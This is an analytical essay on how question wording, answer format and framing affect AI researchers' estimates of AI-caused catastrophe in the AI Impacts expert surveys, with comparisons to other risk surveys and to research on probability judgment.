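# How question wording changes AI researchers' estimates of catastrophe, and whether that shows unformed views

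## What the surveys asked, and of whom

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences about when machines will outperform human workers, what will follow from that, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Their answers to the last question depend partly on its wording. In 2023, one group estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a comparable loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group from the same pool estimated the probability that this would happen because humans failed to control advanced AI systems. Their median was 10%, although their question covered only part of the risk the first group was asked about.

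The estimate for catastrophe through loss of control (10%) should not be higher than the estimate for AI catastrophe of any kind (5%), because an event cannot be more probable than a wider event that contains it. People could also cause a catastrophe with AI systems that obey them perfectly, for instance by using one to design a virus. Many of these researchers may have had no estimate until the survey arrived and made up a number on the spot, guided by whatever the wording brought to mind. In that case, the headline 5% would reflect the question's wording more than the researchers' beliefs. But the two groups may also have differed by chance, or the researchers may hold a real but rough view that 5% and 10% express about equally well.

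### Four waves

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents were researchers who had recently published AI papers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe them as experts in AI research who may well lack general forecasting skill.

Grace told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that the project began by writing to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. The 2016 wave had 352 respondents, according to the count accompanying AI Impacts' paper on the newest wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the people who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (17%) replied. A different survey used the other half.

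The 2023 wave was much larger. AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal, found email addresses for 20,066 authors, and got 2,778 replies from the 18,459 addresses that worked, a response rate of 15%. Adding these venues seems to have made little difference to the results, because Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

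AI Impacts ran the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 of them (about 10%) answered. It then removed nearly a quarter of the respondents because it had invited them by mistake, which left 1,580 for the analysis.

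With response rates of 10% to 17%, one worry is that researchers who fear AI are more likely to answer a survey about it. To reduce this risk, AI Impacts described the topic in its 2023 invitation only as the future of AI progress. It also offered every participant $50, after a pilot in which the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate than the unpaid one. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% finished the survey, so few people quit when asked about extinction. In 2022 only 73% finished, which makes that wave weaker on this point. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods adds that only 10.3% of respondents described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest of theirs, and that the median catastrophe estimate was still 5% among people who had given the subject little or no thought.

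The sample still doesn't perfectly represent the field. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part in 2023 as the average person on the list, and women were about 66% as likely. Portfolio also repeats the 2024 paper's caution that researchers at the frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names.

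### How random assignment isolates the wording

None of this much weakens a comparison between wordings, because AI Impacts designed the survey from the start to assign them at random. For several topics, it wrote more than one version of a question, and the survey software randomly chose which version each person saw. Each group should therefore have roughly the same mix of optimists and pessimists, professors and students. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance can explain, the wording caused the difference. The frame gap is the difference between the average answers of two such groups.

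If worried researchers were more likely to take part, every group would contain too many of them. Each group's estimate would be too high, but the gap between the groups would remain, at least among the kind of people who take part. A skewed sample is therefore a serious problem for estimating what AI researchers in general think, but a much smaller one for testing whether wording changes their answers.

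Random assignment also has a drawback. Each person received only one extinction question, so no individual in the data gave 5% to the whole risk and 10% to a part of it. The evidence for incoherence is therefore indirect. If everyone in the pool would have respected the subset rule, the median answer to the narrower question should have been no higher than the median answer to the wider one, apart from chance differences between the groups.

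AI Impacts itself draws inferences across groups in this way. The *FAQ* argues that if one group puts the risk at 5% or more within a hundred years, and another puts a more specific version of the risk at 5% or more, then the whole pool can be taken to put the total risk, over all time, at 5% or more. That inference is fair if the answers are coherent. But applied to the loss-of-control group's 10%, it implies a total risk of at least 10%, while the people asked about the total risk gave a median of 5%. It is therefore hard to rely on the inference and also accept that 5% at face value.

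### The questions

All three extinction questions begin "What probability do you put on" and contain the phrase "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause they name and whether they set a deadline. In 2023, about half of the respondents received the general version and about a quarter received each of the other two. The general and loss-of-control versions date from 2022, and the hundred-year version was added in 2023.

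Earlier in the survey, nearly everyone also received a different kind of question. It had respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" through neutral to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Unlike the extinction questions, this five-outcome question assumes that HLMI will arrive, though people often treat it as a fourth wording of the extinction question. It also mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, and the probability given to that outcome must add up to 100% with the other four.

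The 2023 results below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Question in 2023 | Distinctive words | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances causing" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Hundred-year | as the general version, plus "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
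| Five-outcome | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

People who cite these questions often omit that AI Impacts has never asked about extinction alone. Every extinction question also includes "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and each respondent has to decide what counts as similar. Researchers might disagree, for example, about whether to include a world in which humans live comfortably but have no say over their future. AI Impacts chose the broad phrase to cover scenarios that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. It acknowledges that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Grace suspects that the share is low, because some respondents wrote in about other kinds of disaster and because, in her experience, AI researchers more often voice concern about things other than extinction. So "AI researchers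 see a 5% chance of human extinction" is a misquotation. Because no wave asked about extinction and disempowerment separately, the ESPAI data cannot show whether splitting them would change researchers' answers.

The surveys also varied the format of questions about when AI will reach some milestone. AI Impacts gave half of the respondents a set of years and asked for the probability of success by each (the fixed-years format), and gave the other half a set of probabilities and asked for the year that went with each (the fixed-probabilities format). The choice of format shifts some answers by decades. But Grace and colleagues used the two formats only for the timing of tasks, occupations and HLMI. Everyone who received an extinction question simply stated a probability. The same paper lists "substantial framing effects" among the reasons to doubt the forecasts, but the examples from its own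 data are timing questions, and it describes respondents' answers on extinction as "mostly consistent". It also cites Karger and colleagues (2023), who found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and notes that a similar, perhaps weaker, effect might apply to AI researchers. Anyone who dismisses the catastrophe estimates because of the timing results therefore has to argue that answers to the extinction questions are also sensitive to framing.

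### The medians by wave

| Wave | Respondents | Five-outcome, "extremely bad" | General | Loss of control | Hundred-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | not included | not included | not included |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 5% | 10% | not included |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | – | 10% | – | – |

The 2016 figure comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace and four co-authors, and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from AI Impacts. The 2024 median for the general question comes from Portfolio, and dashes mark questions for which Portfolio gives no separate median. The respondent counts are for whole waves, and a single median can be based on far fewer people. In 2022, for example, only 149 people answered the general extinction question and 162 answered the loss-of-control version.

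The pattern described at the start of this section appeared in both 2022 and 2023, with the same two medians. Every median in the table, across eight years and four questions, is either 5% or 10%. Baobao Zhang and colleagues got a lower number from a similar population. In 2019 they asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" among their 524 participants was 2%, as Grace and colleagues note.

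The table also shows that the median answer to the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, from 5% to 10%, although the wording stayed the same. That increase is as large as the 2023 gap between the general and loss-of-control versions. The mean rose less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

A few very high answers raise the mean without changing the median, which is why every mean in the 2023 table is well above its median. The median is the middle answer, and because people like round numbers, it tends to be either 5% or 10%, with few answers in between. In 2023, 47% of the people asked the general question and 51% of those asked the loss-of-control question gave at least 10%. A shift of a few people in a hundred can therefore double the median, while a larger shift away from the middle leaves it unchanged. On the five-outcome question, for example, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14%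 in 2022 to 9% in 2023, but the median stayed at 5%.

The 2024 results also combine answers to the three extinction questions. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% across 1,489 answers, with 51% of respondents answering 10% or higher and 26% answering 25% or higher. The Czech site SMARTmania reports the same number of answers and a median of 10% in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The combined mean almost equals the mean for the general version, so the other two versions together must also have averaged about 18%.

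### Framing effects and unformed views

A framing effect is a change in answers that a difference in wording causes but does not justify. Some differences between groups are justified. People who received the hundred-year version gave a lower mean estimate than people who received the general version (14.4% against 16.2%), as they should, because a catastrophe within a century is only part of the risk over all time. The higher answers to the loss-of-control question may be a framing effect, since its narrower wording gives no reason for a higher estimate. Telling justified changes from unjustified ones requires an argument about what each question means, and respondents may not have read the questions as AI Impacts intended.

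Even a clear framing effect doesn't show what respondents thought before they were asked. Someone with an unformed view had no estimate and made one up to answer the question. AI Impacts gets a rough indication of how common this might be by asking how much thought respondents have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The scale runs from "I can't remember thinking about this" to a particular interest, with "enough to have my own views" one step below the top. But a person can also have thought about the matter for years and reached an imprecise estimate, such as a risk somewhere between 1% and 20%. If the survey accepts only a single number, a small difference in wording could determine whether that person answers 5% or 10%, without any change of mind. With one answer per person, researchers can't distinguish this case from an unformed view.

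## Three wordings of the extinction question

### What the subset rule requires

The subset rule follows from a simple sum. For anyone with coherent beliefs, the probability of an AI catastrophe of any kind has two parts:

P(any AI catastrophe) = P(catastrophe through loss of control) + P(AI catastrophe by another route)

The last term cannot be negative, so the loss-of-control term cannot exceed the total. Someone who thinks the other routes add very little risk can give nearly the same answer to both questions, but cannot coherently give a higher answer to the narrower one.

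Because respondents were assigned at random, the rule should also hold between groups, apart from chance differences. But in 2023 the group asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than the group asked about an AI catastrophe by any route. Its mean was higher (19.4% against 16.2%), as were its median (10% against 5%) and its share of answers at 10% or above (51% against 47%). Subtracting the loss-of-control mean from the other mean would give all the remaining routes a probability of minus 3.2%, which is impossible.

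Researchers seem to take those other routes seriously. In the same survey, respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues report that more of them were extremely concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, or about dangerous groups using it to make powerful tools, than about a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were wrong. These ratings don't separate how likely a scenario is from how bad it would be, so they are only a rough guide.

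Some evidence also suggests that loss of control dominates the way people write about AI catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the general question and had each pick the most likely primary cause from four options. Loss of control accounted for 88% of the answers. Kauk thinks the models' estimates plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, so this is weak evidence about the risk itself.

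If loss of control makes up nearly all of the risk, coherent groups would give nearly equal answers to the two questions. If it makes up three quarters of the risk, a general mean of 16.2% implies a loss-of-control mean of about 12%, so the actual mean of 19.4% is about seven points too high. Testing whether the gap is larger than zero is therefore the most lenient check of the rule.

The hundred-year question, with its mean of 14.4%, passes that check. This proves little by itself, since a group that ignored the deadline would also have passed. But the share of respondents who answered 10% or above fell from 47% to 41% when the question included the deadline, a larger drop than chance would normally produce. It makes sense that the deadline lowered the mean only slightly, because the respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2047, and most of them probably expect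 that if AI does cause a catastrophe, it will happen within a century.

### Could chance explain the gap?

Each group's mean depends partly on who happened to land in it. The standard error of a gap measures how far chance typically moves it, and depends on the size of each group and on how widely its answers spread. Grace and colleagues give a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 23 points for the general question and 26 points for the loss-of-control question. Kauk, working from the public answers to the general question, also arrived at 23.0. For 2023, the standard error is therefore

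√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

The gap of 3.2 points is 2.7 times its standard error. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7 times in 1,000. The table applies the same calculation to the other comparisons.

| Comparison of means | Gap (points) | Standard error | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
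| Loss of control minus general, 2023 | +3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7% |
| Loss of control minus general, 2022 | +4.8 | 2.7 | 8% |
| Loss of control minus general, both waves | +3.5 | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| Hundred-year minus general, 2023 | −1.8 | 1.1 | 9% |

The 2022 groups had only 149 and 162 members, too few to establish the violation on their own. But the gap went the same way as in 2023, and combining the two waves, with more weight on the larger one, makes chance an unlikely explanation. (The combined figure treats the waves as independent, which is not quite right if some people took part in both.)

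The medians, 5% and 10%, are weaker evidence of this violation than the means, although they make it look dramatic and are what most people cite when they mention it. About 340 of the 661 people in the 2023 loss-of-control group answered 10% or above. If ten of them had answered below 10%, the group's median would have dropped below 10% too. The share answering 10% or above differs between the two groups by about four percentage points, and chance would produce a difference that large roughly 7 times in 100.

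Much of the gap comes from people who gave high estimates. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, was 19 points for the general question and 29 points for the loss-of-control question in both 2022 and 2023. The 25th percentile must lie between zero and the median, so the 75th percentile was at most 24% in the general group and at least 29% in the loss-of-control group. Naming loss of control seems to have affected how high the more worried respondents' estimates were more than whether people saw a substantial risk.

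The effect of wording is real but small compared with the disagreement among researchers. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. The difference between the two questions accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in the 2023 answers. The median varied about as much with where respondents had studied as with the wording. Grace and colleagues found a median of 10% among respondents who graduated in Asia and 5% among those who graduated in Europe or North America.

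The published 2024 figures don't show whether the violation happened a third time. SMARTmania reports a mean of 18% for all the extinction answers together. Pooling can easily hide a gap between wordings, so the wording may still have mattered even though this mean is close to the general question's. In 2023, the loss-of-control and hundred-year groups together averaged 16.9%, close to the general group's 16.2%, although their separate means were five points apart. The general median had also risen to 10% by 2024, so the medians would show a violation only if the loss-of-control median was above that.

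### Why naming a cause might raise the estimate

People often judge an event to be more probable when they can easily imagine how it would happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied the resulting errors in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. Of these students, 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

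Two of their other experiments resemble ESPAI more closely, because separate groups answered the two versions. In one, students estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the probability of a California earthquake causing such a flood. The average was 2.2% for a flood from any cause and 3.1% for a flood caused by an earthquake. (These are geometric means, which reduce the influence of very high answers.)

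The other experiment took place at a forecasting conference in 1982, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% to the United States and the Soviet Union suspending diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave 0.47% to that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland both happening, so professional analysts evidently make this error too.

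The loss-of-control question may work like the earthquake question. "Future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of a route to catastrophe themselves, while "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" gives them one that is familiar from films and public warnings. AI Impacts suggested a similar explanation for the 2022 result, the representativeness heuristic, or judging how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture. In ESPAI, naming loss of control raised the mean by a fifth, whereas naming the earthquake raised the average in Tversky and Kahneman's study by about two fifths. The ESPAI effect may be smaller because many people already think of loss of control when they read the general question.

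Another explanation is that respondents understood the questions differently than AI Impacts intended. In the loss-of-control question, AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" a catastrophe. A respondent could take the inability for granted and estimate only how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that humans will lose control of advanced AI, and a 25% chance that this would lead to extinction or something similar. The answer AI Impacts wanted is 10% (40% × 25%), but on the other reading it is 25%. A researcher who answered 25% for that reason would have misread the question without being incoherent.

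A small share of such readers could produce the gap. If most of the loss-of-control group averaged 16.2%, like the general group, and the rest read the question this way and averaged 40%, then about 13% of the group reading it this way would raise the mean to 19.4%. These numbers are illustrative, but they fit the fact that much of the gap comes from high answers.

Respondents may also have read the general question too narrowly. Someone who blames careless companies or weak regulation for a catastrophe might not say "AI advances" caused it, but might well attribute it to "human inability to control" AI. For that person, neither event contains the other, so the subset rule doesn't apply.

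Tversky and Kahneman tested a similar objection to the Linda experiment, that some students might have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". They changed that option to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement. The share of students making the error fell to 57%, which suggests that misreading explained some of the original result but far from all of it.

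AI Impacts could run the same kind of test by adding "through loss of control or in any other way" to the general question. If that closed the gap, respondents may have been reading the general question too narrowly, although the added words would also make the two questions more similar in vividness. It could test the conditional reading separately by asking one group how likely humans are to lose control of AI and how likely a catastrophe would be if they did. It could also show some respondents both existing questions together, so that people who understand that one event contains the other could notice and correct an answer that rates the narrower event as more likely.

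Chance is an unlikely explanation given the existing data, but the data can't show whether the cause was the conjunction fallacy, misreading, or both. Either could occur even if respondents already had a view. The analysts at the forecasting conference may well have had views about relations between the superpowers, and a researcher who misreads a question can still give a considered answer to the question they thought they were asked.

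### Extinction, disempowerment and lesser catastrophes

People with coherent views should often give different answers to questions about outcomes of different severity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes literal extinction, the collapse of civilization and permanent human disempowerment. Humanity could survive a collapse and recover, and a researcher could think either a collapse or permanent disempowerment is much more likely than extinction.

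In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts) each estimated the risk of both extinction and a lesser catastrophe from various threats to humanity. The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The table compares the results with those of two surveys that used other definitions.

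| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, extinction | fewer than 5,000 people left, because of AI | 2100 | median 3% (AI experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| XPT, catastrophe | at least 10% of humans dead within five years, because of AI | 2100 | median 12% (AI experts), 2.13% (superforecasters) |
| ESPAI 2023, hundred-year | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, because of AI | 100 years | median 5% |
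| Language researchers, 2022 | catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, because of decisions by AI | this century | 36% agree that it is plausible |

The AI experts' median was four times as high for catastrophe as for extinction, and the superforecasters' median was between five and six times as high. The two questions cover different events, so these differences are not framing effects. Nearly any event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive would also kill at least a tenth of humanity, so the probability of catastrophe should be at least as high as that of extinction. It can reasonably be much higher, because a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity in many ways without causing extinction.

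The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction, while ESPAI's hundred-year question had a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. ESPAI's median could be higher because its question covered more outcomes. But the XPT had few AI experts, and Grace and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 10% for the ESPAI median, so the difference may be due to chance. The XPT's superforecasters gave a lower median, which the definitions alone could explain only if the superforecasters thought disempowerment without extinction was more than ten times as likely as extinction. It seems more likely that they think AI is less dangerous than the researchers do.

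In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2022) asked people who publish at computational linguistics conferences whether they agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Grace and colleagues report that 327 people took part and 36% agreed. The outcome is in one way broader than extinction, because a nuclear war could kill billions without ending humanity. But the cause is narrower than in ESPAI's general question, because "decisions made by AI" seems to leave out people who use AI as a weapon. The subset rule therefore can't determine which of the two questions should get the higher number.

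The answers also use different scales. A researcher who gives a catastrophe a 5% chance might or might not call it plausible. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. If the language researchers used "plausible" to mean a chance of about 10% or more, the two surveys' results would be fairly similar. If they meant 1% or more, they would look considerably less worried than ESPAI's respondents. So the 36% can't confirm or contradict ESPAI's medians.

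An ESPAI answer gives an upper bound on a respondent's estimate for literal extinction, but no lower bound. Extinction is only part of "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a coherent respondent who gives 5% to the whole phrase gives at most 5% to extinction, and could put the entire 5% on disempowerment.

ESPAI comes closest to separating extinction from disempowerment in its ratings of concern. More respondents were extremely concerned about a system with wrongly set goals causing a catastrophe, for example by developing and using powerful weapons, than about powerful AI systems pursuing the wrong goals and reducing people's role in decisions. This is slight evidence against the idea that disempowerment is their main worry. But a reduced role in decisions is much milder than permanent and severe disempowerment, and people can be more concerned about an outcome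 because it is worse, even if they think it less likely.

Other writers often lose the distinction when they repeat the numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the hundred-year mean of 14.4% as the researchers' estimate of "extinction risk", a label that leaves out disempowerment. It lists this figure with estimates from well-known individuals, which range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. It also cautions that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Some of the spread in such lists may therefore come from people estimating different things.

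More recent surveys have not settled how researchers divide the risk between extinction and disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. It adapted ESPAI's general question and kept the two outcomes together. The audience's mean before the event was 50.5%, about three times the mean among ESPAI's researchers. To explain the gap, the paper points to the self-selected audience, the passage of more than two years and changes to the question, including an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI and ranges in place of exact numbers. Because these all differed at once, the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the wording.

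The Forecasting Research Institute has kept asking about deaths. According to Insider.gr's summary of a *Bloomberg* article, its researchers asked in late spring 2026 about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. That definition is easier to check than "severe disempowerment", but it excludes a future in which humans permanently lose power and few die.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey of AI researchers that made news in November 2026. More than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This finding doesn't separate worry about extinction from worry about disempowerment, since a researcher could want a slowdown because of either, or because of much less severe harms.

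## How the answer format and earlier questions change the number

### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

Researchers gave lower catastrophe estimates when they had to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they wrote a single probability. In 2023, the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, while the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment had means of 14.4% to 19.4%. The general version of the direct question averaged 16.2%, 7.2 points above the five-outcome mean. That gap is more than twice the 3.2-point gap between the general and loss-of-control versions, and chance does not plausibly explain it. Even if the five-outcome answers varied as much as the answers to the general question, the gap would be about nine times its standard error.

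If anything, the five-outcome question should have produced the higher number. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist, and AI is presumably more dangerous if it gets that far than if it doesn't. Suppose a researcher sees a 90% chance that HLMI will ever exist, a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, and a 2% chance if it doesn't. She should answer 10% when told to assume HLMI, and slightly less on the general question:

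(90% × 10%) + (10% × 2%) = 9.2%

"Extremely bad" is also a wider category than extinction or permanent disempowerment, since it leaves room for other terrible futures.

Someone with consistent views could still give the lower answer to the five-outcome question if she thinks some kinds of disempowerment are not extremely bad. For example, she might feel neutral about a world where machines make all the decisions and people live in comfort. But this would explain the whole gap only if respondents as a group placed at least 44% of their catastrophe estimate (7.2 of 16.2 points) on such outcomes. That is hard to reconcile with the word "severe" in the general question.

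Grace and colleagues note that the answers to the two kinds of question were close. They suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined may have involved extinction or disempowerment. The medians fit this reading, since the five-outcome and general questions both had a median of 5%. The means don't fit, because extinction and disempowerment are only some of the possible extremely bad outcomes, yet the direct questions about them had higher means. The share of people answering 10% or higher was also higher on the direct questions, at between 41% and 51%, than on the five-outcome question, at 38%.

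One possible explanation comes from research on how people spread probability over a list. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued that people start from an even split across the listed options and then adjust toward what they believe, but not far enough. They called the result partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the list divides up the possibilities. A simple way to write it is as a weighted mix:

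answer = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × belief

Here n is the number of options, and "belief" is the probability the person would give if the list had no influence. The weight λ (lambda) ranges from 0, for someone the list doesn't affect, to 1, for someone who divides the total equally among the options.

A direct question has two implicit options, catastrophe or no catastrophe, so an even split gives each 50%. With five outcomes, an even split gives each 20%. The table shows what a person with a weight of 0.2 would answer.

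| Own belief | Answer to a direct question | Answer with five outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 14% | 8% |
| 20% | 26% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 44% |

This person answers six points higher on the direct question whatever she believes. If her belief is low, both answers are well above it. The formula, applied to the 2023 means of 16.2% and 9%, gives a weight of 0.24 and an average belief of about 5.5%. If that were right, both means would be higher than what the researchers believe on average.

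But the weight can't have been the same for everyone. With a weight of 0.24, nobody could answer below 12% on a direct question, yet half of the general group answered 5% or less. The even split would therefore have to affect a minority strongly. Some people might, for example, write 50% to mean that they have no idea, and put 20% on each of five outcomes for the same reason. They would have to make up 24% of respondents to produce the whole gap. At most a quarter of the general group answered above 24%, and according to Kauk's figures about one person in twenty answered 70% or more, which leaves too few people who could have written 50%. If a tenth of the group wrote 50% for this reason, they would account for three of the 7.2 points. So partition dependence probably explains some but not all of the gap.

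The five-outcome answers show limited signs of even splitting. Respondents apparently couldn't skip this question, so those without a view could easily have entered 20% for every outcome. But 42% of respondents gave "extremely bad" less than 5%, which, under the formula, is possible only if their weight on the even split was below a quarter. Partition dependence also can't explain why the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, because the five options stayed the same.

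Alternatively, the list may have made people think about the other outcomes. The direct questions mention only a catastrophe, so respondents have to think of the alternatives themselves. On the five-outcome question, they also had to give probabilities for two good outcomes, a neutral one and a moderately bad one. Someone who would give a catastrophe 15% when asked about it alone may find that only 8% is left after assigning probabilities to the other four. In that case, the lower number might be the more considered one.

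### Inconsistency within one person

According to AI Impacts, 97% of respondents answered the five-outcome question and 95% answered one of the direct questions. Most people therefore gave two catastrophe estimates, and anyone with the data can check whether each person's two estimates are consistent. Researchers can't compare the direct questions with each other this way, because each respondent answered at most one of them.

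The published totals imply a minimum amount of inconsistency. In the general group, 47% answered 10% or higher. Because the groups were assigned at random, probably about 38% of that group gave "extremely bad" 10% or higher on the five-outcome question, as in the whole sample. If so, at least 9% of the group gave 10% or more on the general question but less than 10% on the five-outcome question. The same subtraction gives at least 13% for the loss-of-control group. The real shares could be much higher, because people who moved in the opposite direction offset others in the totals.

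Grace and colleagues compare the totals for each question in their paper, but they have also published the anonymized answers. In December 2024, AI Impacts released open-source code with a reanalysis of the 2023 data. It would therefore take little work to count exactly how many people answered the two questions differently. The size of each person's discrepancy would be more informative than that number. Someone who gives 5% on one question and 10% on the other may hold an imprecise estimate that covers both, while someone who gives 2% and then 50% more likely had no estimate or misread one of the questions.

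### Percentages and odds

Respondents gave all these answers as percentages, which may be a poor way to express very small probabilities. In a follow-up to the XPT, Karger and colleagues (2023) surveyed college graduates. They showed some of the graduates examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts reports that these estimates were nearly a million times lower than those given under a different prompt. A reduction that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

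Both the examples and the format could have lowered the estimates. Someone who has just read about lightning may choose a similar number for extinction. The 1-in-X format also made tiny probabilities easier to write, since "1 in 20 million" comes more naturally than "0.000005%". To separate the two effects, researchers would need to show one group only the examples and give another only the 1-in-X format.

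If AI researchers responded in the same way, ESPAI's medians would mean very little. In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that they do. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, so an answer of 5% would be hard to explain. Many respondents also gave much higher answers, and Grace asks what 10% and 50% mean if 5% means less than 1%. She accepts that many of the answers of 0% and 1% might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but points out that correcting them would not change the median. If 30% of respondents wrote 1% and meant practically zero, correcting their answers would lower the mean by only 0.3 points.

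These are good arguments against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and rounded it up. But rounding can't explain the college graduates' answers either, because nobody who believes the risk is 1 in 20 million would round it to a number almost a million times larger. More likely, many of them had no number in mind and built one from what the survey gave them, whether a percentage box or a comparison with lightning. Grace's argument about rounding doesn't rule out that AI researchers did the same, because Grace assumes they have a "real guess".

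When she wrote the *FAQ* in October 2025, she knew of only one observation of the effect, and she calls it "extreme and surprising". She adds that even if the effect were common, nobody has shown that the 1-in-X answers are more reliable. This seems right, because an example such as lightning can make people's estimates too low just as easily as a percentage box can make them too high. A fairer version of the question would use both rare and common events as examples.

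Grace also expects that if the effect were real and lasting, people would lower their estimates sharply as they thought more about AI risk and came across other unlikely events. Instead, the median estimate was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. But worried people may simply think about the topic more, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge for a similar result, so this difference doesn't show how further thought would affect any one person's estimate. Grace and colleagues also suggest that AI researchers' expertise and quantitative training may protect them from such large swings, but ESPAI has not tested this.

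The XPT's superforecasters, who have long practice at stating probabilities, offer a partial check. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. That is far below ESPAI's 5%, but tens of thousands of times higher than 1 in 20 million. So people used to working with small probabilities can give much lower estimates than AI researchers do and still be far above the one-in-millions range.

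AI Impacts could settle much of this in a future wave by asking a random part of the sample to answer in the form "1 in X", without giving examples. A median still near 1 in 20 would show that the percentage format wasn't inflating AI researchers' estimates. If the median fell to 1 in 10,000, it would be hard to argue that most of them had an estimate before taking the survey.

### Round numbers

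Even people with a settled view usually report it as a round number. This heaping appears in the five-outcome answers. Grace and colleagues list the medians of seven groups, such as academics, people in industry and graduates of Asian universities, for each of the five outcomes. Of these 35 medians, 32 are multiples of five. The median for "extremely bad" is 5% in all seven groups, so any differences among them don't show up in the median.

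Because answers heap on round numbers, the median can stay the same even when many answers change. On the five-outcome question in 2023, 42% of respondents gave "extremely bad" less than 5%, 38% gave it at least 10%, and the remaining 20% gave it at least 5% but less than 10%. Most of this last group probably wrote exactly 5%, so the median stays at or near 5% as long as the middle respondent is in that group. The share answering 10% or higher fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but the median didn't change.

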